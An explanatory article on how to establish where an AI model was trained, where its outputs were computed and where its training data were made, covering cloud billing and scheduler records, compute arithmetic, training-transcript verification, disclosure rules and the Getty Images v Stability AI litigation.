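# How to establish where an AI system was trained, where its outputs were computed and where its training data were made

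## What it means to say where an AI system's work was produced

Establishing where an AI system was produced means finding out where people gathered and labelled its data, where computers trained it, and where computers later produced its outputs. A location claim is a statement that one of these acts happened at a particular place. Copyright owners, export-control officials, data-protection regulators and carbon accountants all have reasons to test such claims, and the company they are asking about usually holds most of the evidence.

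"Where was it made?" sounds like a question with one answer. For a model it rarely has one.

### From data to answer

Developing a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, starts with collecting data. The developer's software downloads web pages, books or images and writes copies to disk. Other programs then remove duplicates and junk, usually making more copies. The website's server, the downloading machine and the disk may each be in a different country.

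Developers mostly buy annotation, the human work of writing, labelling or ranking training examples, from outside firms. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) found that many French technology companies look for these workers both in France and in low-income, mostly French-speaking countries such as Madagascar. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 firms that operate across 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mainly for North American and European clients. Its leading example is Sama, an outsourcing company headquartered in San Francisco, whose employees in Kenya classified disturbing material for the training of ChatGPT. A contract with a San Francisco firm would therefore be poor evidence of where those labels were made.

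The training run is the computation that uses data to set a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It takes many GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) working together for weeks or months. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model, puts a realistic run for the larger version at about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Developers often follow the main run with smaller ones, called fine-tuning, which they can do in a different building.

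Once the training run ends, the weights are a file that can easily be moved. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, describe a Chinese developer whose engineers spent more than eight weeks in China preparing data and adjusting their training program. In March 2025, four of them flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, and trained the model on about 300 servers that their employer had rented there. They returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters (its weights). Finding those weights on a disk in Beijing would not show where the model was trained.

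When someone uses the model, they send a prompt, and a server holding a copy of the weights computes an output. Engineers call this inference, but that word also means reasoning from evidence, so "computing an output" is clearer here. A large provider may keep copies of the weights in many data centres and send each request wherever there is spare capacity, so two questions in one conversation can go to different countries. Occasionally, people produce the answer instead of a model. Tubaro and colleagues call it "AI impersonation" when people act fully or partly in place of an unreliable algorithm. Their work is then produced wherever those people are.

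Last, the provider keeps logs of prompts, answers, times and errors, which it uses for billing and catching abuse. It may store them far from the machine that computed the answers, and staff in yet another country may read them.

### Four kinds of place

People who argue about location often confuse where the machines are, where the company is registered, where its staff work and where its users are. For the video platform TikTok, these are in several different countries. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) examined an Irish company, TikTok Technology Limited, whose users were in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The company stored their data on servers in Singapore and the United States, and staff in China could access it remotely. The statement "TikTok handles this data in Singapore" would be correct for some of the servers but wrong for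 the others, the company, the staff in China and the users.

The most common mistake is to infer where a system was trained from where its staff work. An engineer in London can start a training run in Oregon from a laptop, and the run leaves nothing in London except the engineer's own records. The company's place of registration is even weaker evidence, because a company can register in a country where it has no engineers or computers. Both facts can be useful, but for questions other than where the computation took place.

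### Regions, rented machines and resellers

Many developers rent their machines from cloud providers, which pool large numbers of computers and assign them to customers on demand. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute, states that a customer generally does not know exactly where the rented resources are, but may be able to specify a country, a state or a data centre. In practice the customer usually picks a region, which is the provider's name for a group of data centres in one area. The region setting therefore seldom identifies the building.

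How much customers can check depends on what they rent. A customer who rents a bare machine chooses its operating system, storage and programs, and can test the machine or keep records of each job. A customer who uses a finished application through a web page controls almost nothing underneath it. Most people who use a chat assistant use it this way and see only its answers.

A reseller buys computing capacity and sells it on, so the customer's invoice carries the reseller's name and address. The operator of a data centre, the owner of the servers in it and the user of those servers may also be three different parties. A 2026 advisory for data-centre operators on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' notes, warns that restricted chips or sanctioned users may be in a building through the operator's tenants and sub-tenants.

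The Malaysian case had similar layers. According to Huang and Lin, the Chinese developer first dealt with the data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. Anyone reading only the contract would have correctly identified a Malaysian customer in a Malaysian data centre, but missed the Chinese developer behind it.

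### Why the place matters

Copyright applies country by country. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over the training of an image generator, it had to prove that the training happened in the United Kingdom, and in its original claim it inferred this from where Stability's employees were (Freshfields, *High Court refuses Stability AI’s application for summary judgment*).

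US export controls still apply to a restricted American processor after it leaves the United States, and even a foreign operator may be liable for what it hosts, according to the advisory on Mondaq. The engineers with the suitcases took data to the chips, so no chip had to enter China. Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but that servers with Nvidia chips are not controlled goods under that law, according to an AFP report in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). US controls also no longer depend only on location, because the remote-access rule that BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, issued in November depends partly on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

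The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company send personal data out of the European Economic Area only under certain conditions. The Irish regulator counted remote access to TikTok's data from China as a transfer to China, even though the data were stored in Singapore and the United States, and fined the company €530 million. In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings of infringement but sent the corrective orders back, according to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*. By the end of that month the regulator was reconsidering its ban on the transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

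Carbon accounts depend on the electricity supply where the computation ran. The Apertus team trained its model at CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, which runs on hydropower. The team estimated that the main run used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, assuming that each of 4,096 processor modules drew 560 watts for 90 days. On a grid that emits 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (a round number chosen for illustration), the same run would account for 2,500 tonnes, compared with close to zero at CSCS. The carbon figure is therefore reliable only if the claim about where the model was trained is correct.

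Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, it does not matter for many purposes where the machine was. *Article 2* covers providers (those who develop a system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name) and deployers (those who use one in their work) in countries outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Recital 22*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that a European company could otherwise contract work out to an operator abroad, which would run a high-risk system there on data from the Union and send back only the results.

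The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article requires only that the output be used there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), a legal analysis, treats the difference as material. A foreign provider whose customer forwards a result to Paris without the provider's knowledge falls under the article's wording but arguably outside the recital's. The article is the operative provision. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

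The Act treats training similarly. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the copying for training took place. This duty does not settle which country's copyright law governs the copying itself, so the place of training still matters in an infringement suit.

### Making the claim testable

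The claim "It was made in X" becomes testable once it specifies the act, the object, the machine, the period and how precisely the place is defined.

Leaving out even one of them, such as the act, can make a claim ambiguous. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the Swiss model's successor, counts roughly 2 million GPU-hours for the logged production runs (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). That figure excludes later training stages, evaluation and side experiments, and the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. The logged runs also continued from earlier training. "Apertus 1.5 was trained on this machine" could therefore refer to the logged runs, to all the project's computing, or to everything that shaped the weights since the first version. The ambiguity does little harm here because the developer has documented the machine well, but it could decide the outcome of a dispute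 over a secretive company's model.

Suppose a company registered in Dublin sells a model called Tarn and advertises it as "made in Ireland". Someone might instead make any of the following four claims about it.

| Act | Object | Machine | Period | Place, and how precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights of Tarn 2, from the first step of the main run to the last | One cluster of 2,048 rented GPUs | 2 March to 30 May 2026 | Finland, one named building |
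| Computing an output | One answer, identified by its request number | The server that processed the request | 14 September 2026, 10:02 UTC | Somewhere in the EU |
| Storing data | All prompts from German customers, with backups | Disks in one cloud region | Every day since 1 January 2026 | The Frankfurt area |
| Making data | 40,000 pairs of answers that people ranked for fine-tuning | The annotators' own laptops | November 2025 to January 2026 | Madagascar, no town given |

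All four claims can be true together, and none of them locates anything in Ireland. Each would be confirmed or refuted by different evidence. A job record showing that the run moved to Sweden for its last week would refute the first. One good record is enough to confirm the second, because it concerns one answer. The third is much harder to establish, because it covers every prompt on every day and a single stray backup in Virginia would refute it. If a support engineer read those prompts from India, the storage claim would still be true, but the access might well create a transfer under data-protection law, which is a separate claim. The fourth would be wrong if the contractor had passed some of the work to a subcontractor elsewhere, which it may have done without telling anyone in Dublin.

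More precise locations are also harder to prove. A customer worried about data transfers may only need to know that the work was done somewhere in the EU, but an auditor who wants to inspect the machines needs the address.

### Terms of evidence

Direct evidence records the act. For Tarn's training run, it might be a log the cluster's software wrote as the job ran, listing the machines it used. An indirect signal makes a location claim more or less likely without recording the act, such as the company renting space in Finland or most of its engineers living in Helsinki. Concluding that Tarn 2 was trained in the Finnish building because the company usually trains there is inference from general usage. Whether such signals can ever prove a location claim depends on how they combine.

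Direct evidence can still be false or incomplete. Throughout the Irish inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the regulator that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been stored there. The company was in a position to know, and its statement directly addressed where the data were stored. Because the statement covered all the data, a single exception was enough to make it false.

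The party with the burden of proof must establish the disputed fact, and loses if the evidence leaves the matter open. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. At trial, English civil courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not, and criminal courts require much stronger proof. Before trial the standard can be far lower. When Stability tried to end Getty's claim over training early, the court let the claim continue because it still had a reasonable prospect of success.

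Who has the burden of proof depends on the law. Getty had to prove where another company's computing had taken place. Under the GDPR, a company that sends data abroad must be able to show that the data remain protected. The Irish High Court held that the regulator did not have to examine Chinese law independently, since a gap in TikTok's own assessment was enough for a finding against it.

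## Records of a training run and how to check them

A company that has to prove where it trained a model usually has plenty of records showing who paid for the chips, what work they were assigned and how the training data reached them. For example, the developer of Tarn 2, the invented model from the table of claims above, says it ran the training on 2,048 rented GPUs in one building in Finland from 2 March to 30 May 2026. An investigator with access to the company's files could expect to find most of the following.

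| Record | What it shows about place | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | A region code for each charge, with machine type, hours and dates | The cloud provider and its customer, or a reseller | Reserved machines cost money even when idle, and the bill rarely identifies the model |
| Job-scheduler log | The named machines that ran each job, and when | Whoever operates the cluster | Machine names are only labels, and an administrator can edit the log |
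| Storage settings | The region that holds the data and the saved copies of the model | The developer and the storage provider | Chips can read data from another region, and files can move later |
| Data-transfer entries | How much data left one region for another, and when | The cloud provider and its customer | The transfer may be a backup, and disks carried by hand leave no entry |
| Hardware purchase list | Delivery addresses and serial numbers of chips | The buyer, the seller and the shipper | The owner may move the chips, rent them out or never switch them on |
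| Access log | The account and network address behind each sign-in | The developer and the provider | The address is the engineer's, and a private network can disguise it |
| Saved copies of the model (checkpoints) | Sometimes machine names or file paths in the attached settings | The developer | The weights are the same wherever someone copies them, and copying can reset the dates |

The cloud bill is a good place to start because the provider and the customer both have a copy, so a forged one can be checked against the other. Each charge normally carries a region code, such as europe-north1, Google's code for its data centres in Finland. Billing records from Amazon Web Services (AWS) were part of the evidence in Getty's case against Stability AI. But a bill shows only that someone rented machines in a region, not what they ran on them, and a company that trains on its own machines won't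 have one.

The log from the scheduler, the program that queues jobs on a cluster and assigns them to machines, is a more direct record of the training run. Its entry for Tarn 2 might list job 48113 on servers fi-001 to fi-256, starting on 2 March at 06:14. At eight GPUs per server, that accounts for all 2,048 GPUs. But an administrator chose the "fi" prefix, so it doesn't establish where the servers are. To identify the building, the investigator needs an inventory that links each server name to a serial number and a rack. If the developer rents the servers, probably only the provider has that inventory.

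Some providers also give customers carbon reports. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), AWS launched a console in April 2026 that breaks emissions down by service and region, and Google Cloud offers a breakdown by project, region and service. A carbon report that lists Finland probably isn't independent confirmation of the bill, since the provider is likely to calculate both from the same usage data.

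### Matching the records to one another

To link the released weights to the building where the model was trained, the investigator first computes a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A file with the same hash in the developer's storage should be the last checkpoint of the run. The dates of the earlier checkpoints should fall within the scheduler's jobs without unexplained gaps. The job records list the servers used, and the inventory gives their location. The bill should show the same number of machines in the same region on the same days.

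Suppose the developer quietly moved the run to Sweden for its last week. The Swedish machines would need the latest checkpoint and the rest of the training text. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes for each parameter (weight), or 0.7 terabytes if Tarn 2 has 50 billion parameters. At 4 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), the full 21 trillion tokens take up 84 terabytes, and a week's share of a 90-day run is about 6.5 terabytes. The transfer entries for late May should therefore show roughly 7 terabytes leaving Finland. If the developer already had a copy of the text in Sweden, it would only need to send the checkpoint. If someone carried the data there on disks, as the engineers who flew to Malaysia did, there would be no transfer entry.

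Agreement between records is stronger evidence when different parties control them. Five files from the developer's servers may agree because one administrator edited them all. A match between the developer's scheduler log and the provider's copy of the invoice is much more convincing, because neither company can easily change the other's files.

### Checking the bill against the computation

There is also an arithmetic check that needs very few documents. For a language model, the computation in a training run is roughly

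computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the unit is a single addition or multiplication. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, use the same formula to estimate the emissions of thousands of models, and put the multiplier between 5 and 8 depending on the design. Dividing the computation by the useful speed of one chip gives the chip-seconds the run needed, and dividing by 3,600 turns those into chip-hours.

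With invented numbers for Tarn 2:

- Computation: 6 × 50 billion × 21 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- Useful speed: a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which the run achieves 40%, does 4 × 10¹⁴.
- Chip-hours needed: 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 = 4.38 million.
- Chip-hours billed in the Finnish region: 2,048 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 4.42 million.

The two figures are within about 1% of each other, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the 40% was an assumption. The run would have needed 5 million chip-hours at 35% and 3.9 million at 45%. If the last week had run in Sweden, the Finnish bill would have been for 4.08 million chip-hours, which is within that range. The calculation would therefore not detect the move, though the scheduler log or the dates on the bill might show it.

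A bill that is far too small is more informative. Even at their theoretical peak, the chips would need 1.75 million hours for this much computation. If the developer's only Finnish bill was for 1 million hours, those machines did not do the whole run as described. That doesn't show that the rest happened in another country. The developer might own more machines in the same building, have started from existing weights, or have exaggerated the number of tokens. It might have used lower-precision arithmetic, which many chips do about twice as fast. Or Tarn 2 might be a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the full parameter count overstates the computation. The investigator would have to rule out these explanations before looking for machines abroad.

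A bill that is too large is even weaker evidence. Developers restart failed runs, pay for idle machines and run experiments, and Wang and colleagues multiply their time estimates to allow for restarts, debugging and warm-up. The computing allocation for Apertus 1.5 was more than four times what its logged runs used, and nobody would suspect its team of hiding anything. But the surplus could also have been used to train a different model. Even a matching bill doesn't show which model was trained, and this is its main weakness. A bill for 4.42 million chip-hours in Finland would fit any model of about the right size.

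The accounting can also start from the data centre instead of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips have done, a verifier re-runs some of the listed jobs, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. A Swedish data centre could in principle use this method to show that it had no spare week in which to train Tarn 2. But the verifier has to re-run the jobs on machines that both sides trust, which the paper calls "a tall order".

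### What developers publish

Outsiders seldom see these records. They have to rely on what developers publish, and the law does not require developers to publish where they trained a system.

In the EU there are two documents. The first belongs to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign and follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories fill in a *Model Documentation Form*, and the EU's AI Office sees the parts meant for regulators only if it asks for them. The second is a public summary of the training data, which every provider of a general-purpose model must publish on a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description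 of their training datasets. Many developers also publish a model card, a short description of a model and how they made it. The fields that come closest to place are these:

| Document | Field | What the developer must give | Place of computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | Training time | Calendar days, and hardware days by type of chip | No |
| EU documentation form | Computation | Total operations, to two significant figures | No |
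| EU documentation form | Energy | Megawatt-hours, or "N/A" if a compute or hardware provider has not supplied essential information | No |
| EU documentation form | How data was obtained | Methods of collection, and resources used for annotation | No |
| EU documentation form | Scope of data | Subject, language and geography of the data | No |
| EU public summary | Provider | Name and contact details, plus a representative if the provider is outside the EU | No |
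| EU public summary | Crawled data | Crawler names, months of collection, geography of the content, main domains | No |
| EU public summary | Other sources | A description, which covers data that people labelled for the provider | No |
| California's law | Datasets | Sources or owners, types of data, dates of collection and first use | No |
| Hugging Face's model-card template | Compute region | The region where training ran | Yes, but optional |

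The other fields in the two EU documents don't cover it either. "Geography" in both refers to the geography of the content, so a developer that trained in Texas on Portuguese web pages would name Portugal or Brazil.

The documentation form gives the AI Office enough for the arithmetic check, since it contains the computation, the hardware days and the parameter count. The check would be crude because hardware days need only be reported to one significant figure. Tarn 2's 184,320 would become 2 × 10⁵, which covers anything from 150,000 to 250,000. National authorities get only broad ranges for some of the same items.

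In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every public summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. The duty to publish a summary had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duty began.

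Model cards could fill the gap, and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, has a line for the compute region in its template. Hardly anyone fills it in. Wang and colleagues collected what developers had disclosed about the 5,227 distinct models on the site with more than 5,000 downloads as of August 2025, in the cards themselves and in linked technical reports:

| Disclosed item | Models | Share |
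|---|---|---|
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18.25% |
| Number of chips | 414 | 7.91% |
| Training hours | 179 | 3.42% |
| Training region | 54 | 1.03% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.29% |

To estimate emissions, the team needed a region for every model. When a developer had not disclosed one, the team inferred it from the organisation's computing infrastructure or affiliations or, failing that, used a global average. This is reasonable for a worldwide total, where errors partly cancel out. But the study's map, which attributes 23,000 tonnes of emissions to the United States and 20,000 to China, is not reliable evidence of where any particular model was trained, because much of it is inferred from general usage.

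The information developers disclose can be wrong. The team discarded 46 of 338 models with published emissions because the figures were unreliable or implausible. One model card gave 0.04 grams of carbon dioxide for training a text classifier, which is about what a GPU causes in one second.

Published emissions can indirectly indicate where a model was trained. Meta reports two figures for its Llama models, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives them as 11,390 tonnes and effectively zero for Llama 3.3. The first is "location-based" and reflects the grid that supplied the electricity. The second is "market-based" and takes into account Meta's purchases of renewable energy, so it can't be used to locate the chips. If Tarn's developer reported 3,700 megawatt-hours and 260 tonnes on the location basis, that would be about 70 grams per kilowatt-hour. This would rule out a grid that runs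 mainly on coal, but it would fit several European countries, and the developer might have calculated the tonnage from a national or worldwide average instead of the local grid's figure.

It is no easier to establish where the best-known models were trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Nine named the company that supplied their computing, but this doesn't show which of that company's regions they used. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final run took. The index scores disclosure of where data workers are, but not of where the training ran. AI21 Labs published its training computation in 2024 but no longer did in 2025, so it helps to keep a dated copy of any figure that may be needed later.

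### Proving a run from its saved steps

Since 2021, researchers have worked on records that would let a developer prove to a sceptical outsider that a particular training run produced a particular set of weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls such a record a training transcript. It consists of the training settings, the data in the order the developer used them, and the checkpoints. However, a dishonest developer can invent a transcript.

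*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines several ways of detecting a fabricated training transcript. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and the method ties both to the dataset. The developer hashes every item of data, combines the hashes into a single starting number, and generates the initial weights and the data order from it. If the developer later substitutes a different dataset, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints.

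The second test uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. If the transcript is genuine, each checkpoint should therefore show the greatest advantage on the batch of data immediately before it. A verifier can test this on 1% of the data, and the new tests together take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

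The most direct test, which also takes the most computation, is to repeat part of the training run. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and measures how far the result is from the checkpoint the developer saved. The two never match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences, so the verifier compares the gap between them with how far the weights moved from one checkpoint to the next.

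Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they retrained with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs, as well as ones with made-up checkpoints in between. When the team secretly added data to one segment, the memory test missed it, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. But the weights had changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and re-running it revealed the addition. A small amount of extra data can still go undetected, so they say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which developers now use a lot in the later stages of training, because the model learns from its own attempts and the data therefore don't exist in advance.

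*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking published research, adds a commitment made during the run. After each pass through the data, the scientist combines the hashes of that pass's checkpoints into a single value and posts it to a public ledger. Only after this posting are the segments that another scientist will re-run chosen, by a random draw based on something nobody could have known beforehand. The first scientist can then delete the rest, which saves a lot of storage. If 10% of the segments were fake, 20 random checks would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of hitting at least one of them.

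These checks can tie a set of weights to its data and to a real computation, but they don't show where the computation took place. Training steps give the same result, apart from the small random differences, on the same type of chip in any country. A verifier in Toronto can therefore re-run a segment from Finland, but if Tarn 2 had spent its last week of training in Sweden, every Swedish segment would pass too. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer with unusual hardware could repeat a segment on its own cluster, and an inspector could watch in the Finnish building. The inspector would learn that the cluster can do the work now, but not whether it did the work in April.

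The ledger entries help a little in establishing where the training took place because they fix dates, though the entries themselves could have been posted from anywhere. If the developer posted a commitment to a set of checkpoints on 14 April, those checkpoints existed by then, and the investigator knows which scheduler jobs and lines of the bill to look at.

Using the transcript to establish where a model was trained requires linking the model's weights to particular chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the verifier has logged snapshots of the weights from the chips and requires the developer to produce a transcript that would yield each snapshot. The snapshots would show which chips took part. Someone would still have to establish where those chips were at the time, perhaps with the tamper-proof signing hardware that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building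 around chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

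## A court test of where a model was trained: Getty Images v Stability AI

In Getty Images v Stability AI, which the High Court in London heard between 2023 and 2025, Getty had to prove where a model was trained while Stability held nearly all the records. Stability accepted that it had used at least some pictures from Getty's websites to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The main dispute about the training was where the copying had happened.

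Getty complained about the downloading of pictures, which is a separate step from running the GPUs. All versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a dataset assembled by the German non-profit LAION. It contains the web addresses of 5.85 billion pictures, with captions, but not the pictures themselves, so anyone who trains on it must first download them. Getty alleged that Stability had downloaded some of them to computers in the UK while developing and training the model.

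Getty was also suing in Delaware, where it alleged that Stability had trained the model in the United States. Stability argued that the two cases contradicted each other. According to Bristows' *Getty Images UK claims against Stability AI to proceed to full trial*, the judge disagreed because a company can train a model in the US and still download pictures in the UK. For example, a developer in London might save a few thousand pictures to a laptop to test a filter.

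Only one paragraph of Getty's original claim connected any of this to the UK, and it relied on the inference from where Stability's developers lived and worked. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the judge accepted that Getty could hardly have offered more at that stage, because it had no access to the relevant information.

### Stability's evidence

In July 2023 Stability applied to end this part of the claim without a trial. Its main witnesses were its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, and its chief financial officer, Peter O'Donoghue. *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2023), the ruling of 1 December 2023 (number 3090 in the High Court's series for that year), covers their evidence in detail.

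In November 2021 Stability secured a large cluster of GPUs in AWS data centres in the United States. Mostaque said that a German academic, Robin Rombach, first contacted him in late May 2022, and that he gave Rombach and a colleague access to the cluster. The two researchers lived outside the UK and used the cluster to develop their earlier research into the model released that August. A press release from Rombach's university in Munich was consistent with this.

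O'Donoghue looked through the cost and billing pages of Stability's AWS account and said every processing service Stability had used to train the model was in a US region. He acknowledged that the account did not separate work on Stable Diffusion from the company's other work, a common weakness of cloud bills.

Staff at Stability's Notting Hill office used standard laptops. O'Donoghue said the office had no racks of GPUs, nor the power and cooling they would need, and he produced a list of the IT equipment bought since 11 February 2022.

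**The staff survey.** Mostaque ruled out some employees by their job titles. He had the HR team ask the others whether they had ever worked on Stable Diffusion and ask managers about people who had left. He gave the court no evidence of the replies, but said he was "confident" that no UK employee had worked on the model. He later identified six more people in the UK and had the legal team repeat the exercise for them.

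The survey was the weakest of the four, and Mostaque's assurance about local computers also depended on it. He accepted that people working on the model would have connected to the cluster from their own computers, but said that none of those computers was in the UK because none of those people were. If the survey had missed somebody in London, that assurance would have failed too. The region setting and the bill would have been unaffected, but they could not show what was on a laptop.

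### The evidence that pointed the other way

Some of Getty's best evidence came from interviews with Mostaque. In one, uploaded to YouTube in August 2022, he said that "the LAION guys" had been "here" and that some were Stability employees. He also described getting programmers out of Russia and fast-tracking their UK residency. In a podcast that December, he talked about bringing Ukrainian developers to the UK. Stability's barrister replied that the programmers could have been working on other products. That is possible, but Mostaque didn't mention the programmers in the second witness statement he made shortly before the hearing.

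O'Donoghue also found several data-transfer charges on the bill with the AWS code for its London region. He was confident that none of the transfers involved training data, but he had "yet to determine exactly what they relate to". He was confident partly because he believed nobody in the UK had trained the model, so this conclusion also depended on the survey. The charges were small, but Getty's expert, Hany Farid, pointed out that the data could still include many images, and Stability did not challenge this.

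A Stability engineer explained that the transfers were between AWS data centres in London and the United States, and had not gone to anyone's laptop. This only partly helped Stability, because if the transfers had carried Getty's pictures to a server in London, the copies on that server could have infringed UK copyright even if no one in the office had handled them.

A confidential plan for moving work to AWS suggested that Stability had been using other computers beforehand, which the AWS bill would not cover. Stability's barrister told the court that the earlier machines were in the US too, but no witness had given evidence of it.

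The dates didn't fit together well either. Mostaque said that nobody at Stability worked on image models in 2021. But in an interview uploaded in January 2023, he said that work on several kinds of AI, including image models, had started about 14 months earlier, and suggested that Rombach had first contacted him in February 2022. In Farid's experience, a model of this type takes nine months or more to reach its final training stage. A survey of who worked on a model has to cover the whole period of the work, and nobody could say with confidence when work on this model began.

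Farid also thought it likely that the developers had used local machines alongside the cloud to save money. Stability's engineer rejected the point about cost, but he had only joined in May 2023 and did not deny that local machines had been used.

### Why the claim went to trial

The judge thought Stability had the better evidence. She wrote that if this had been the trial, Stability's witness statements would have strongly supported a finding that no training or development took place in the UK (Lambert, 2023, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*). But at this early stage Getty needed only a realistic case, as opposed to a fanciful one, and the judge had to consider evidence that might reasonably be expected to be available by trial.

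This explains how the inference from the location of the development team could survive even though the judge called it "somewhat weak". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Justice Joanna Smith rules Getty UK copyright lawsuit v Stability AI can proceed* (2023) reproduces the passage. The inference was enough once Getty added the interviews and the other material. Stability's application could succeed only if the judge took Mostaque's statements at face value, and the inconsistencies gave her reason not to.

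She listed seven matters on which she expected disclosure, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents, to produce more evidence:

1. What the development and training consisted of, when they started and where they took place.
2. What the AWS transfers to London were for.
3. What computers Stability had before February 2022.
4. What Stability moved under the AWS migration plan, and why.
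5. What arrangements Stability had with LAION's staff, which computers they used and where they worked.
6. The same for the Russian and Ukrainian programmers.
7. What each member of the UK development team actually did.

It is a good checklist for any dispute of this kind. Most of it concerns what particular people did on particular machines, which cannot be determined from a region setting.

### Getty's late details

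Stability disclosed about 9,000 documents, totalling 78,000 pages. Getty received redacted copies in November 2024 and unredacted copies in January 2025. The trial was due to start on 9 June. Getty served 28 pages of new details on 4 April and applied on 15 April for permission to rely on them. The judge refused permission for most of them on 1 May, as Smith explained in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Until then, she wrote, Getty had made "little more than a placeholder case" about training and development.

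In the new document, Getty also dropped its allegation that the "final training", in which Stability used the finished datasets, had happened in the UK. That left its allegation about development, meaning the earlier work of preparing data and testing tools.

Getty's most substantial new allegation concerned the DeepFloyd team. Nobody disputed that three of its four members lived and worked in the UK. According to Getty, the team had filtered LAION-5B to make a smaller dataset, which Stability then used to train some versions of the model. In a YouTube presentation, two of the team had shown a screenshot of pictures from a LAION dataset displayed in notebook software, which lets a programmer run code and see the results on one page.

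From there Getty had to make several more inferences. It argued that notebook software usually keeps its contents on the user's own computer, so displaying the pictures had probably saved copies in the UK. It also argued that the team must have tested its filters on small "trial datasets" and would have downloaded those to make the tests run faster. This is a plausible account of how data scientists work, but no document mentioned any trial datasets, even though "dataset" had been one of the search terms for disclosure. Two members of the team had also said in written statements that they never downloaded images from LAION datasets or worked on Stable Diffusion.

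The judge rejected this part mainly because Getty raised it too late. Stability would have needed to search for more documents, question its witnesses again and perhaps find another expert within a few weeks. She did not decide whether the notebook software had saved any pictures. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, thought some of the new lines of enquiry were worth pursuing. It is unclear what they would have produced if Getty had raised them in January.

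Other allegations of downloading were weak regardless of date. Getty had found a document saying that Stability had hired two people in the UK to curate data, and inferred that they had downloaded images. The judge read the document and found that they worked on datasets belonging to Stability's clients. Getty also inferred downloading from a chat message comparing "alpha and beta", which it took to be datasets but described elsewhere in the same pleading as models. A third inference relied on a plan to pay an outside firm for annotation, but Getty didn't know whether the plan had gone beyond a trial.

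### How the claim ended

Getty could still question Stability's witnesses about the documents, so the claim now depended largely on their testimony at trial. According to Taylor Wessing, the witnesses were fairly adamant that all the work took place on cloud servers outside the UK. They also said that nobody would have needed to download the training datasets to a UK computer, and that the computers there were not powerful enough for training.

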